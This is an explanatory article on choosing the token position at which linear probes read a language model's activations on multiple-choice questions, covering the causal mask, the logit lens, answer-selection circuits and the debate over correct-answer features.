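# Where to read a probe on multiple-choice questions: the answer prompt or the option tokens

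## What does it mean to probe a multiple-choice question at a chosen token?

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they hold. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, a probe can estimate from these activations, without using the model's reply, which option is correct or which option the model is about to give. Researchers use such estimates to study how models arrive at their answers and to look for knowledge that the replies do not show.

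A language model produces a vector of activations for every token, or piece of text, at every stage of processing, so the researcher has to choose which vectors to probe. The *read position* is the token, or set of tokens, whose activations the probe receives. It is most often the colon after the word "Answer", but some researchers read at the tokens of each option, and others average over many tokens.

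### One question, token by token

Language models process text as *tokens*: words, parts of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. Take the following question, laid out in the prompt format that Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, used for their experiments on multiple-choice answering:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?

Options:
(A) Venus
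(B) Mercury
(C) Mars
(D) Earth

Answer: (
```

The correct answer is Mercury, option B. The prompt stops after an opening bracket, so that the natural next token is a letter. A simple split gives 37 tokens:

```
1 Question   2 :   3 Which   4 planet   5 is   6 closest
7 to   8 the   9 Sun   10 ?   11 [blank line]
12 Options   13 :   14 [newline]
15 (   16 A   17 )   18 Venus     19 [newline]
20 (   21 B   22 )   23 Mercury   24 [newline]
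25 (   26 C   27 )   28 Mars      29 [newline]
30 (   31 D   32 )   33 Earth     34 [blank line]
35 Answer   36 :   37 (
```

Real models split text into tokens in slightly different ways. Some join a punctuation mark to the line break after it. Longer options also take several tokens, whereas "Mercury" takes one in this example. Wong and colleagues wanted the token that closes each option, so they had to accept a plain newline, a full stop joined to a newline, or a double newline.

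### Layers, the residual stream and the causal mask

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, picture a transformer as a row of columns, one for each token. At the bottom of each column the model looks up an *embedding*, a vector of d numbers that stands for the token, and combines it with information about the token's place in the text. A stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or so, then updates the vector. Each layer has two main parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward network, which works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and do not overwrite it. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector of token t after layer l is

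h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + attention output + feedforward output.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the *residual stream*. At any layer it equals the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added, and information stays in it unless a later layer removes it. Most of the probes discussed here read the residual stream. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the two models Wong and colleagues used in their experiments, has 28 layers, so the planet question alone produces 37 × 28 = 1,036 vectors that a researcher could probe.

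Attention works as a weighted sum. For each token the model computes a similarity score with every other token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the other tokens' contributions with those weights. A model that predicts text from left to right also applies a *causal mask*. Before computing the weights, it sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes the weight of that token exactly zero. The attention output at token i is then

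a(i) = Σ α(i, j) · v(j), summed over j ≤ i only,

where v(j) is the contribution of token j and α(i, j) its weight. Jurafsky and Martin give the reason: predicting the next word would be trivial if the model already had access to it.

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between tokens, and the mask applies at every layer, so a token's vector at any layer depends only on that token and the ones before it. If option D changes from "Earth" to "Saturn", the vectors of tokens 1 to 32 stay the same at all 28 layers, and only those from token 33 onwards can change. Similarly, the vector at "Mercury" contains no information about the two options below it.

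To produce its reply, the model multiplies the last token's vector from the final layer by an *unembedding* matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In the example, only token 37's vector is used directly in this step. The other 36 tokens can influence the letter only through information that attention has carried from them into the last column.

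### The candidate read positions

Researchers have tried most of the obvious places to read. In the planet question they are these:

| Read position | Tokens in the example | Vectors per question |
|---|---|---|
| Option label | 16, 21, 26, 31 (the letters A to D) | 4 |
| Option content | 18, 23, 28, 33 (the planet names) | 4 |
| Option boundary | 19, 24, 29, 34 (the line breaks) | 4 |
| Pooled option span | 15–19, 20–24, 25–29, 30–34, each combined into one vector | 4 |
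| End of options | 34 (the blank line after "Earth") | 1 |
| Colon | 36 | 1 |
| Opening bracket | 37 | 1 |

Token 34 appears under two names because it is both the line break that ends option D, as other line breaks end the other options, and the first token at which the whole question is available to the model. The next three tokens form the *answer prompt*, which cues a reply but adds no facts about planets. The *final prompt token* is the last token in the prompt, in this case the bracket. Many prompts end at the colon instead, and chat models often add template tokens.

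When an option has several words, a researcher who reads the probe at the option's content must also choose among its tokens, and usually takes the last one. *Pooling* avoids that choice by combining the vectors at all of those tokens, most simply by averaging them. For Mercury, this is the mean of the five vectors at tokens 20 to 24.

The design of the probe depends on the number of vectors per question, shown in the last column of the table. The option positions give four vectors and the later positions give one, and researchers usually use a different kind of classifier for each case.

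### The two usual forms of linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what each intermediate layer of a network contributes. The researcher keeps the network's weights fixed and fits only a linear classifier to the activations. Alain and Bengio found that the classes became steadily easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. In a language model, the researcher chooses which token to probe as well as which layer.

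The probe is restricted to linear functions because a more powerful classifier might work out the answer itself from whatever facts about the question the vector contains, and we would then learn little about the model from its success. A linear probe can do little more than detect a distinction that the model already represents along some direction. Even so, its success shows only that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it.

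**A yes/no classifier for each option.** The probe receives the vector h of one option and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b),

where w is a learned vector of weights, b is a learned constant, and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The same w and b serve all four options. To get an answer to the whole question, the researcher scores each option and takes the highest. If the planet question yields 0.30 for Venus, 0.45 for Mercury, 0.10 for Mars and 0.05 for Earth, the probe's answer is Mercury, even though no option reaches 0.5. Only the order of the scores counts, so the constant b makes no difference to the answer.

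Wong and colleagues trained and tested probes of this kind at the option boundaries, using 2,365 four-option school science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. They used 90% of the questions for training and the rest for testing. They kept all four options of a question in the same set, so that no probe was tested on an option from a question it had trained on.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because three in four options are wrong, so a probe that always answers "no" scores 75% without having learned anything. Researchers therefore report AUC and top-1 accuracy. AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct option scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, and its chance level is 0.5. Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions on which the highest-scoring option is correct, and its chance level is 25%. A probe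 can rank the options within every question perfectly and still have a lower AUC, because AUC also compares options from different questions. This happens if the probe gives high scores to every option of an easy question and low scores to every option of a hard one.

**A four-way classifier for the whole question.** This probe receives one vector h, from a token such as the colon, and has a separate weight vector for each of the four answers. It computes

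p(k) = exp(w_k·h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4,

which is the softmax function again. The four probabilities add up to one and the probe's answer is the largest. Chance accuracy is 25%, or 1/k for a question with k options. That figure assumes that the correct answers fall evenly on the four letters. If B were correct in 35% of the questions, a probe could reach 35% by always answering B, and 35% would be the fairer baseline.

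In the four-way form, the second class could stand for either "the letter B" or "the second option in the list", because the two always go together in an ordinary prompt. The yes/no form mostly avoids this ambiguity. Researchers separate the two meanings with *label permutation*, which reassigns the letters but leaves the option contents in place. If the planet list is labeled C, D, A, B from top to bottom, Mercury is still the second option, but the correct letter is now D.

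### Which answer serves as the training label?

Either form of probe needs labelled examples. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, train two probes that differ only in their labels. The *knowledge probe* learns to predict the benchmark's correct answer, and the *prediction probe* learns to predict the answer the model gives when it always picks its most probable next token. Both are linear classifiers with one class per option, and both receive the same vector, from the last token of the answer prompt.

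Suppose the model gets the planet question wrong and writes "A", for Venus, when the correct answer is "B", for Mercury. Its activations at token 37 form a single vector h, which is labeled B in the knowledge probe's training set and A in the prediction probe's. If the question is in the test set instead, both probes are correct when the knowledge probe outputs B and the prediction probe outputs A. In that case, the knowledge probe gets Mercury from the model's activations even though the model answers Venus.

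The two labels are identical on every question the model answers correctly, so how well a study can tell the two kinds of probe apart depends on how often the model errs. Park and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answered 90.9% of the questions correctly on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, and 58.8% on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The labels therefore differ on about 9% of ARC-Challenge questions and about 41% of TruthfulQA questions. With so few disagreements, a probe trained on ARC-Challenge could learn to predict the model's own answers and still look much like a knowledge probe.

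Published descriptions do not always distinguish between the correct option and the option the model selects. Wong and colleagues define their label as 1 when an option is correct, but they describe the experiment in terms of the option that the model will select. The two labels differ only on questions that the model gets wrong. Those are probably few on ARC-Easy, so the choice of label should hardly affect the probes' overall accuracy, but the results are weaker evidence about what happens on those questions.

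### What a researcher may want to learn

Behind the choice of token, classifier and label there are at least three different questions that a researcher may have about the model.

One is which option the model internally ranks above the others as the right answer, whatever its letter. In the planet question, that might be Mercury or Venus.

Another is which letter the model will output. To produce it, the model has to match the option it ranks highest to that option's label, and it can fail at that step. Under the permuted labels above, a model that ranks Mercury highest should output "D". If it outputs "B", it may have ranked the options correctly and then attached the wrong letter.

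The researcher may also want to know which facts the model stored in its weights during training, which is a separate question from how it ranks the options. Wong and colleagues designed a set of questions that require no stored facts, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?", followed by four colours. A model can rank "white" first because the prompt supplies the answer. The planet question does require a stored fact, but a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks it. Park and colleagues point out that a model may answer a question correctly in free text and then choose the wrong option when the same question comes with a list. The fact is then in the weights, but a probe on the multiple-choice prompt will find it only if the model has brought it into the activations at the token where the probe reads.

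## Why do studies usually read at the answer prompt?

Researchers who probe multiple-choice questions usually read at the last token before the model's reply. The model has processed the whole question by then, and it calculates its choice of letter from that token's vector. The token is also the same in every prompt, each question gives a single vector, and the researcher can compare the probe's answer with the model's own. These advantages apply almost as well to the line break at the end of the options, except that the model doesn't calculate its letter directly from that token's vector.

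### Advantages that the end of options shares

The causal mask prevents a token from using information from later tokens, so a single reading of the whole question has to be taken late. The colon and the bracket come after all four options, but so does token 34, the blank line after "Earth". The answer prompt adds no facts, so the need to cover the whole question is not a reason to prefer the colon to the end of the options.

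Reading at a fixed token has an advantage over reading at the option content. Vectors at "Venus" and "Mercury" differ from the embedding onwards, so a probe there might learn that certain words tend to appear in correct answers. The bracket has the same embedding in every prompt, so a probe on that embedding can do no better than always give the most common answer. Anything a probe detects at the bracket in higher layers must have come from other tokens through attention. A line break after the last option offers nearly the same control, though tokenizers differ slightly in how they join it to a full stop.

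The token at the answer prompt is often the same across one model's prompts but different between models. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025), the prompt for Ministral-8B ends with "The best answer is", while the prompt for Qwen3-8B ends just after the opening quotation mark of an answer field. These different endings could cause part of any difference between probes on the two models. Researchers also choose the ending for reasons unrelated to probing. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues ended their prompts with an opening bracket so that the model would put its probability for each letter on one token instead of spreading it over several nearly identical ones.

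Having one vector per question saves storage, and the researcher doesn't have to choose among the tokens of a long option. Reading at the end of the options has the same advantages. In both places, however, a four-way classifier is more likely to overfit on a small benchmark than a yes/no classifier that reads at each option. With N training questions, the four-way classifier learns four weight vectors from N examples, while the yes/no classifier learns one weight vector from 4N examples, though these are related.

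Park and colleagues measure how far the probe's probabilities for the options differ from the model's own. A researcher could make the same comparison with a probe at the end of options. The advantage of the final prompt token is that the probe and the model's output step both use vectors at that token. If they disagree, it cannot be because the information was at another token and never reached the final one.

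### The letter scores are a linear function of the last vector

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector h at the final prompt token. In the common form of this step, RMSNorm, it divides h by its root mean square, RMS(h), which is the square root of the average squared component. It then takes the dot product of the result with one row of the unembedding matrix for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of letter k is

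z(k) = u_k · h / RMS(h),

where u_k is the row for that letter. RMSNorm also multiplies each component by a learned constant, which Lieberum and colleagues fold into the matrix that follows, so u_k here includes it.

The four-way probe described earlier computes w_k·h + b_k. If we set w_k = u_k and b_k = 0, the probe's four scores are the model's four letter logits multiplied by RMS(h). Because RMS(h) is positive, this doesn't change which score is largest, so the probe picks the model's highest-scoring letter on every question.

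Suppose h = (1, 3) and the rows for A, B, C and D are (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The probe's scores are then 2, 4, 3 and 1. The model's logits are these scores divided by RMS(h), which is √((1 + 9)/2), or about 2.24, so they are about 0.89, 1.79, 1.34 and 0.45. B is highest in both, although the softmax probabilities differ because the scores are further apart than the logits.

There must therefore be weights that let a prediction probe succeed at the final prompt token in the last layer, though training may not find them. High accuracy there is a check that the researcher has extracted the right activations and matched them to the right labels, but it tells us nothing new about the model. If accuracy is low, there may be too few training questions, or the probe may be reading a token other than the one that produces the letter. In the planet prompt, the guarantee applies to the bracket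 but not to the colon before it.

If the model answers 90% of questions correctly, a knowledge probe with the same weights (w_k = u_k) also gets 90% right. The baseline for a knowledge probe at the last layer is therefore the model's own accuracy, not the 25% expected by chance. A probe that reaches 90% there may only be reproducing the model's answers.

Researchers face the same issue with *activation patching*, in which they copy activations from one run of a model into another to test whether those activations affect the output. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), notes that success is "logically guaranteed" when researchers patch the whole vector at the last token in the last layer, since the model predicts the next token from that vector.

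Before the last layer, the answer prompt token is not guaranteed to encode the model's choice, because later layers can still change the choice or bring it in from other tokens for the first time. A probe on this token has to fail at the embedding and should succeed at the last layer, so the informative result is the layer at which its accuracy rises.

### The logit lens, a probe with no trained weights

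The *logit lens* applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer. The researcher takes the vector h(l) at the final prompt token after layer l and calculates u_k · h(l) / RMS(h(l)) for each letter k, as if the network ended there. This is a linear probe whose weights come from the model, so it needs no training questions and cannot overfit. But it detects the choice only once the model represents it in the directions that the output step uses, whereas a trained probe can detect it in any direction.

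In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) show how late this makes the logit lens in detecting the answer. They tested Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B on three sets of four-option questions. These were MMLU, an exam-style benchmark; HellaSwag, in which the model picks the best ending for a passage; and Colors, a synthetic task in which the prompt states the answer ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?"). They applied the logit lens at the last token and also patched that token's vector, one layer at a time.

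The patching experiments used several versions of each question, with the correct option in different positions. Suppose yellow is option A in one version and option B in another. Each patch replaced the last token's vector at layer l in the first version with the one from the second, to test whether the model's answer changed from A to B. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, patching changed the answer in the Colors task only at layer 24 or later. Layer 24 was also decisive on HellaSwag, though patching had a small effect at layers 22 and 23. In the other two models the decisive layers were different, but again there were only a few.

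With the logit lens, by contrast, the chosen letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. The choice was present at the last token by layer 24 but took a few more layers to appear in the form that the output step uses. In those layers, a weak logit-lens score is poor evidence that the choice is absent, and a trained probe might well find it.

### How the choice reaches the last token

The derivation shows that the choice is available at the final prompt token by the last layer, but it doesn't show where the model made the choice. To find where, researchers look for a *circuit*, the set of components (feedforward networks and attention heads) that carry out a task and the connections between them. An attention head is one of several attention units that work in parallel within a layer, each with its own weights.

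Lieberum and colleagues looked for this circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, using six MMLU topics on which it did particularly well. The residual stream is a sum, so for a given RMS, each component adds its own term to the logits. The researchers could therefore calculate how much each of the model's 5,120 heads and 80 feedforward networks directly raised the correct letter's logit above the average of the four. Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 feedforward networks) supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When the researchers patched in the outputs of all 45 from a prompt with a different answer, they recovered most of the model's accuracy on that answer.

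The 32 heads included a group named *correct letter heads*. At the final token, these heads attend mostly to the label of the correct option and raise that letter's logit. The label's vector cannot contain the information that its option is correct, because "B" comes before "Mercury" and its vector is the same whatever planet follows. The information about which label to pick therefore has to come mainly from the final token.

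Lieberum and colleagues traced that information to earlier heads, which they called *content gatherers*. These attend from the final token to the last tokens of the correct option's content. The most prominent is in layer 24, and the correct letter head with the largest direct effect is in layer 40. On this account, the bracket's vector first receives information from "Mercury", and a later head uses that information to find "B" and copy the letter to the output.

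This is the best direct evidence for reading at the answer prompt, but it doesn't explain why the content gatherers attend to "Mercury" and not to "Venus". Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the final token holds a compressed form of the question, which the heads match against each option. The model would then compare the options at the answer prompt. Alternatively, the vector at "Mercury" might already mark it as the best option, and the heads would only collect a result computed elsewhere. Only in this second case could a probe find the model's choice before the answer prompt.

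The patching results from Olmo do not settle the matter either. Yellow is correct in both versions of the corn question, and only its place in the list changes. If the last token's vector already contained "yellow" at layer 20, replacing it with the vector from the other version would not change the answer. The decisive effect at layer 24 shows when information about the option's place or letter arrives, not when the model picked yellow. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute this effect to a single attention head, which fits with this step moving information from earlier tokens.

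The circuit also depends on the model having learned the format. Lieberum and colleagues found that Chinchilla 70B scored 68% on MMLU when graded by letter and 65% when graded by the text of the options. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% by letter, about chance, and 32% by text. The smaller model had some of the knowledge but could not turn it into the right letter, so its letter logits would be a poor measure of that knowledge.

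Lieberum and colleagues also could not explain some results. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects once the rest of the network could respond to the patch. On prompts where B was correct, nearly all of the 45 components had a negative total effect. The general account of heads that look up a label is convincing, but the roles of individual components are less certain.

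### From a place in the list to a letter

Models seem to represent both the letter and the option's place in the list at the last token. Wiegreffe and colleagues found signs of this when they replaced the labels A, B, C and D with Q, Z, R and X. The logit lens showed that Olmo first gave probability to A, B, C and D, and switched to the new labels only at layer 29. Layer 29 was again the important one when they patched between prompts with letter labels and prompts with number labels, keeping the correct option in the same place. They suggest that layer 24 supplies the option's place and layer 29 supplies its label.

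Mueller and colleagues proposed that the model first computes the position of the correct option, a number from 1 to 4, and then looks up the label at that position. To test this, they separated the two steps by patching between prompts in which both the labels and the position of the correct option differed.

Suppose the first prompt labels its options A to D and lists Mercury, the correct answer, second. The other prompt labels them P, Q, R and S and lists Mercury fourth, so its correct answer is S. If the patch transfers the correct answer's place in the list, the model should output D, the fourth label of the first prompt. If it transfers the letter, the model should output S. If the patch has no effect, the model should still answer B.

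This test used synthetic questions about colours and questions from ARC-Easy. One method patched the whole vector. Another, *distributed alignment search*, learned a set of directions in the vector and patched only those. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's output matched the prediction, at each method's best layer.

| Task and model | Place, learned directions | Place, whole vector | Letter, learned directions | Letter, whole vector |
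|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, Gemma-2 2B | 93 | 77 | 97 | 100 |
| Colours, Llama-3.1 8B | 91 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 100 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| ARC-Easy, Gemma-2 2B | 88 | 74 | 94 | 100 |
| ARC-Easy, Llama-3.1 8B | 84 | 72 | 99 | 100 |

The last column is close to 100% everywhere, as expected from the guarantee at the last layer. The place scores are more informative because nothing guarantees them. In Gemma and Llama, the learned directions did clearly better than the whole vector, which suggests that the vector also holds other information and that patching all of it disturbs that information. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants in a later open competition on the benchmark used non-linear functions to improve substantially on the methods for locating such variables. These vectors may therefore contain more information than the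 scores in the table show.

Mueller and colleagues patched at two tokens, the correct option's label and the last token. In Gemma, they found the option's position first at the label, in the middle layers, and then at the last token. The causal mask largely rules out the label as the place where the model stores its decision, because the label comes before the option's content. But the label's vector can contain its position, for example that it is the second label. A model that has settled on this option can then copy that position to the last token and use it to look up the letter.

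The same probe at the last token may detect different things at different layers. In Olmo, it could be predicting the option's position at layer 25 and its label at layer 30, and accuracy on ordinary prompts would not show the change.

### Label preferences also reach the last token

Some of what attention brings to the final token has little to do with the content of the options. In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) changed only the option labels on questions from MMLU and from RACE, a set of reading-comprehension tests. Mistral-7B answered 80.4% of the easier RACE questions correctly with the labels A to D and 54.5% with i to iv. That was the largest gap they found, and the average across models and benchmarks was about 10 percentage points.

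*Path patching* is a form of activation patching that changes one attention head's output while holding the others fixed. In LLaMA2-7B, it showed that a small number of heads had a sizeable effect, nearly all of them between layers 15 and 25 out of 32. The two heads with the largest effects attended from the last token mainly to the option labels, and one of them gave the most weight to the label the model then output.

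These heads closely resemble the correct letter heads in Chinchilla, but LLaMA2-7B's accuracy rose slightly when Yang and colleagues set the outputs of the heads they had identified to zero. The comparison with Chinchilla is loose, because LLaMA2-7B scored only 36.5% on MMLU with the usual labels and Yang and colleagues selected heads for their sensitivity to label changes. Even so, a head's attention to the chosen label does not by itself show that the head helps the model find the right answer.

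A preference for certain labels affects which letter the model outputs, so a prediction probe at the final token has to pick it up. A knowledge probe might learn to discount this preference. When the two probes disagree, the cause may therefore be a bias towards a label rather than a misjudgment of the option's content.

### What experiments at the last token cannot detect

Suppose two models both answer "B" to the planet question. One compares the four planets at the bracket in layer 24. The other selects Mercury at the blank line after "Earth" in layer 15, and copies the result to the bracket in layer 24. A researcher who patches only the bracket's vector will see the letter start to change at layer 24 in both models. To tell them apart, the researcher would also have to patch the blank line. Patching it in layers 15 to 23 should change the second model's answer but not the first's.

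Wong and colleagues raise this objection to earlier patching work. Their probes at the end of options could decode the winning option's position before their probes at the answer prompt could decode its letter.

The problem affects probes as much as patches. If a probe at the bracket fails at layer 20, the model may not have ranked the options yet, or it may have ranked them at a different token. Some information may never reach the last token, because a one-letter reply doesn't require copying separate assessments of Venus, Mars and Earth there, even if the model made them while reading the list.

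These circuit studies also provide little evidence about wrong answers, which are the cases that separate a knowledge probe from a prediction probe. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only between prompts that the model answered correctly, Mueller and colleagues removed any example it got wrong, and Lieberum and colleagues chose topics on which Chinchilla did well. When a model answers "A" to the planet question, its heads may have gathered the content of Venus, or they may have gathered Mercury and then looked up the wrong label. A probe at the bracket could recover Mercury in the second case but might have nothing to recover in the first.

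## What can an option's own tokens reveal about the answer?

A model could evaluate each option while processing it and encode the result in that option's own tokens. A probe on those tokens could then detect the result well before the answer prompt. But the causal mask prevents the tokens from attending to later text, so the probe can't detect a judgment that depends on later options.

### The text available at each token

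The table shows these limits for the planet question. The question comes first, so every token listed has access to it.

| Token | Options available | What the vector could contain |
|---|---|---|
| 16, label A | None | Nothing about any option |
| 18–19, "Venus" and its line break | Venus | A judgment of Venus |
| 21, label B | Venus | A judgment of Venus, nothing about Mercury |
| 23–24, "Mercury" and its line break | Venus, Mercury | A judgment of Mercury, and whether it is better than Venus |
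| 26, label C | Venus, Mercury | The better of the two, nothing about Mars |
| 28–29, "Mars" and its line break | Venus, Mercury, Mars | A judgment of Mars, and the best of the three |
| 31, label D | Venus, Mercury, Mars | The best of the three, nothing about Earth |
| 33, "Earth" | All four | The best of the four, if the option ends here |
| 34, blank line | All four | The best of the four, with the list complete |

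The last column lists what the model could compute under the causal mask, but it may not compute any of it. "Earth" and the blank line after it differ slightly because option D could have continued after "Earth", for example as "Earth's moon", and only the option boundary shows that the option is over.

Although each label comes before its own content, a probe at the labels could find the answer by elimination. Suppose each label's vector recorded its place in the list and whether the model had already found a correct option. A linear probe could then score each label by its place, minus 10 if an earlier option was correct. For the planet question, this gives 1 for A, 2 for B, −7 for C and −6 for D, so B scores highest. The same rule works wherever the correct option is in the list.

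Top-1 accuracy would be 100%, even though none of the tokens the probe reads has access to its own option. AUC would be only about 0.85 if correct answers were spread evenly over the four positions, because label A scores 1 whether or not option A is correct. Researchers therefore can't assume that a probe at the labels will perform at chance.

### The correct-answer feature

One hypothesis is that models answer these questions using a *correct-answer feature*, a direction in the activations at the end of each option that scores how correct the option is. Attention heads at the final prompt token would then only have to find the option with the highest score. If such a direction exists, a yes/no probe at the option boundaries should be able to learn it. Wong and colleagues found that linear probes there could often decode correctness.

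In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector into a sum of recurring directions that researchers can try to interpret. One group of directions on the tokens of the 1945 option appeared to represent "correct answer", and attention heads at the end of the prompt attended to tokens where these directions were active. Weakening these directions on the 1945 option and adding them to another option changed the model's answer.

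This is causal evidence, which a probe alone can't provide. However, Kamath and colleagues changed all the tokens from the content of one option up to the content of the next, so the experiment doesn't show whether the important token was "1945", the line break or the following label. It also covers only one question, and 1945 is the right year whatever the other options are.

### Answers that depend on later text

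The hypothesis is harder to support for questions where whether an option is right depends on the other options. Suppose the question is "Which of these planets is closest to the Sun?" and the first option is Venus. Venus is wrong if the next option is Mercury, but right if the other options are Mars, Earth and Jupiter. The vector at "Venus" is the same in both prompts, so no probe on it can be right about both.

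Questions that ask for the "best answer" have the same problem. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2025) suggests that models may regard several options as correct and pick the least incorrect one. If the correct answer is option D, "all of the above", a model that judged A, B and C separately would mark each as correct, but the answer key would count all three as wrong.

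A post on the forum LessWrong, *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, gives the example of asking which of two hands would win at rock-paper-scissors. If the first option is "rock", whether it is correct depends entirely on the second option.

The model could still keep a running comparison in these cases, even though it can't reach a final verdict at each option. It could give "rock" a middling score, then give "paper" a higher score because it beats rock, or "scissors" a lower one because it loses to rock. Either way, the highest-scoring option would be correct. "All of the above" could also score higher than the three true statements before it. A yes/no probe could then have high top-1 accuracy even though its scores for early options didn't reliably indicate whether those options were correct.

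A running comparison doesn't help if the question comes after the options. The vector at "Mercury" is then computed without the question, so it cannot encode how well Mercury answers it. If the model still answers correctly, it must match the options to the question at a later token.

### An experiment with the options first

The LessWrong post tests this with Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It uses two prompt formats, one with the question before the options and one with the question after them. It also uses four sets of questions: ARC-Easy, additions of single-digit numbers, definitions to match with a word, and a task in which the model only has to find a given word among the options.

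The author chose three combinations of model and question set with at least 90% accuracy in both formats: Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct on ARC-Easy, Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct on the definitions, and Llama 3.2 3B on the word-finding task. On ARC-Easy, the 70B model scored 98.6% with the question first and 91.8% with the options first.

For each combination, nearly the same attention heads together supplied 80% of the direct effect on the correct answer in both formats, and the heads with the largest effects were in the same order. The author concludes that the models mainly use a similar mechanism in both formats, which can't be a correct-answer feature because such a feature is impossible when the options come first.

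The accuracy results are less clear. The post says that putting the options first lowers accuracy only slightly, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.6% to 55.2% on one set of questions, and the 70B-Instruct model fell from 80.8% to 44.4% on another. Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct improved on one set, from 41.8% to 74.8%. The author required 90% accuracy in both formats, which selected cases where the model doesn't need judgments at the option tokens. A model that depends on those judgments would do badly with the options first and would have been excluded.

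The author also notes that the experiment covers only Llama 3 models and direct effects. A head that helps compute a correct-answer feature in an early layer might affect the output only through later heads, and so might not appear in the lists. The most important limitation is that the same heads could use a correct-answer feature when one is available and other information when it isn't.

### How the same head can use different information

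The similarity score in attention comes from two vectors. Each head computes a *query* q at the token that receives information, and a *key* k at every token it can draw on. The key is a linear function of the vector h at that token, k = Wh, where W is a matrix that the model learned in training. Leaving out scaling and adjustments for position, the score for option i is

S(i) = q · k(i) = q · (W h(i)) = (Wᵀq) · h(i).

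This has the same form as the yes/no probe's w·h, with w = Wᵀq. But a probe uses the same w for every question, while the head's w depends on the query and so can change with the question.

Suppose that the vector at each option boundary has only two components. One is higher the nearer the planet is to the Sun, and the other is 1 if the model has marked the option as correct and 0 if it hasn't. If the head's w is (1, 1), it adds the two:

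| Option | Vector, question first | Score | Vector, options first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | (3, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Mercury | (4, 1) | 5 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Mars | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Earth | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |

The head attends most to Mercury in both formats, so it would appear in both of the LessWrong lists. But the mark contributes to its score only when the question comes first. Real attention scores also seem to combine several kinds of information. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) separate the space of queries and keys into small interpretable parts and find that high attention scores arise when query and key features align within these parts.

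Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found evidence that a model can work in both ways. They gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct short lists and asked it, for example, to find the fruit. When the question came after the list, the queries of a small set of heads at the answer prompt carried the criterion "is this a fruit?". The researchers copied these queries into a prompt with a different list and a question about another category. In 86% of cases, the model then picked the item in the new list that fitted the copied criterion. When the question came before the list, copying the queries had almost no effect.

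They suspected that when the question came first, the model had already marked the matching item while reading the list. To test this, they replaced the vectors at each item's tokens with vectors for the same word in a neutral text. This keeps the meaning of "peach" but removes any record that it matches the question. Before the replacement, the model answered nearly every question correctly in both orders. Afterward, accuracy fell to 46% with the question first but was still 96% with the question last.

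Next, Sen Sharma and colleagues marked a single wrong item by copying in its vectors from a prompt in which it was the right answer, and made sure that no other item was marked. They also replaced the vectors at the answer prompt with those from a prompt that asked for a third item. When they made this second change in the early or middle layers, the model chose the marked item rather than the answer to either question.

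The heads that carry the criterion remained partly active even when the question came first. When the researchers copied these heads' queries from a question-first prompt into a question-last prompt, the model followed the copied criterion in about 40% of cases. This could explain why the LessWrong lists were so similar. The planet prompt puts the question first, so its option tokens may well hold such marks. However, the tests of the marks used simple categories and asked the model to name the item, so it had no letter to look up.

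A similar effect appears in reading-comprehension tests. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) put the passage before or after the question and options. When the passage comes last, the option tokens have no access to it, but the final prompt token does. Across 21 models and four benchmarks, average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, the latter being about the same as with no passage. If the models could do all of the matching at the final token, the order should matter much less.

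Ok and Lee then ran the passage-last prompt but replaced the option tokens' vectors in the middle and later layers with those from the passage-first prompt. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 60.5%, so the replacement vectors carried useful information about the passage. However, they recovered only 6 of the 15 points lost by putting the passage last, and the information may not have been a judgment of whether each option was correct.

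They also tried the reverse, preventing the option tokens from attending to the passage when it came first. Accuracy fell to 42.5%, well below the 54.5% for the passage-last prompt. The option tokens cannot attend to the passage in that prompt either, so the block probably disrupts other processing as well.

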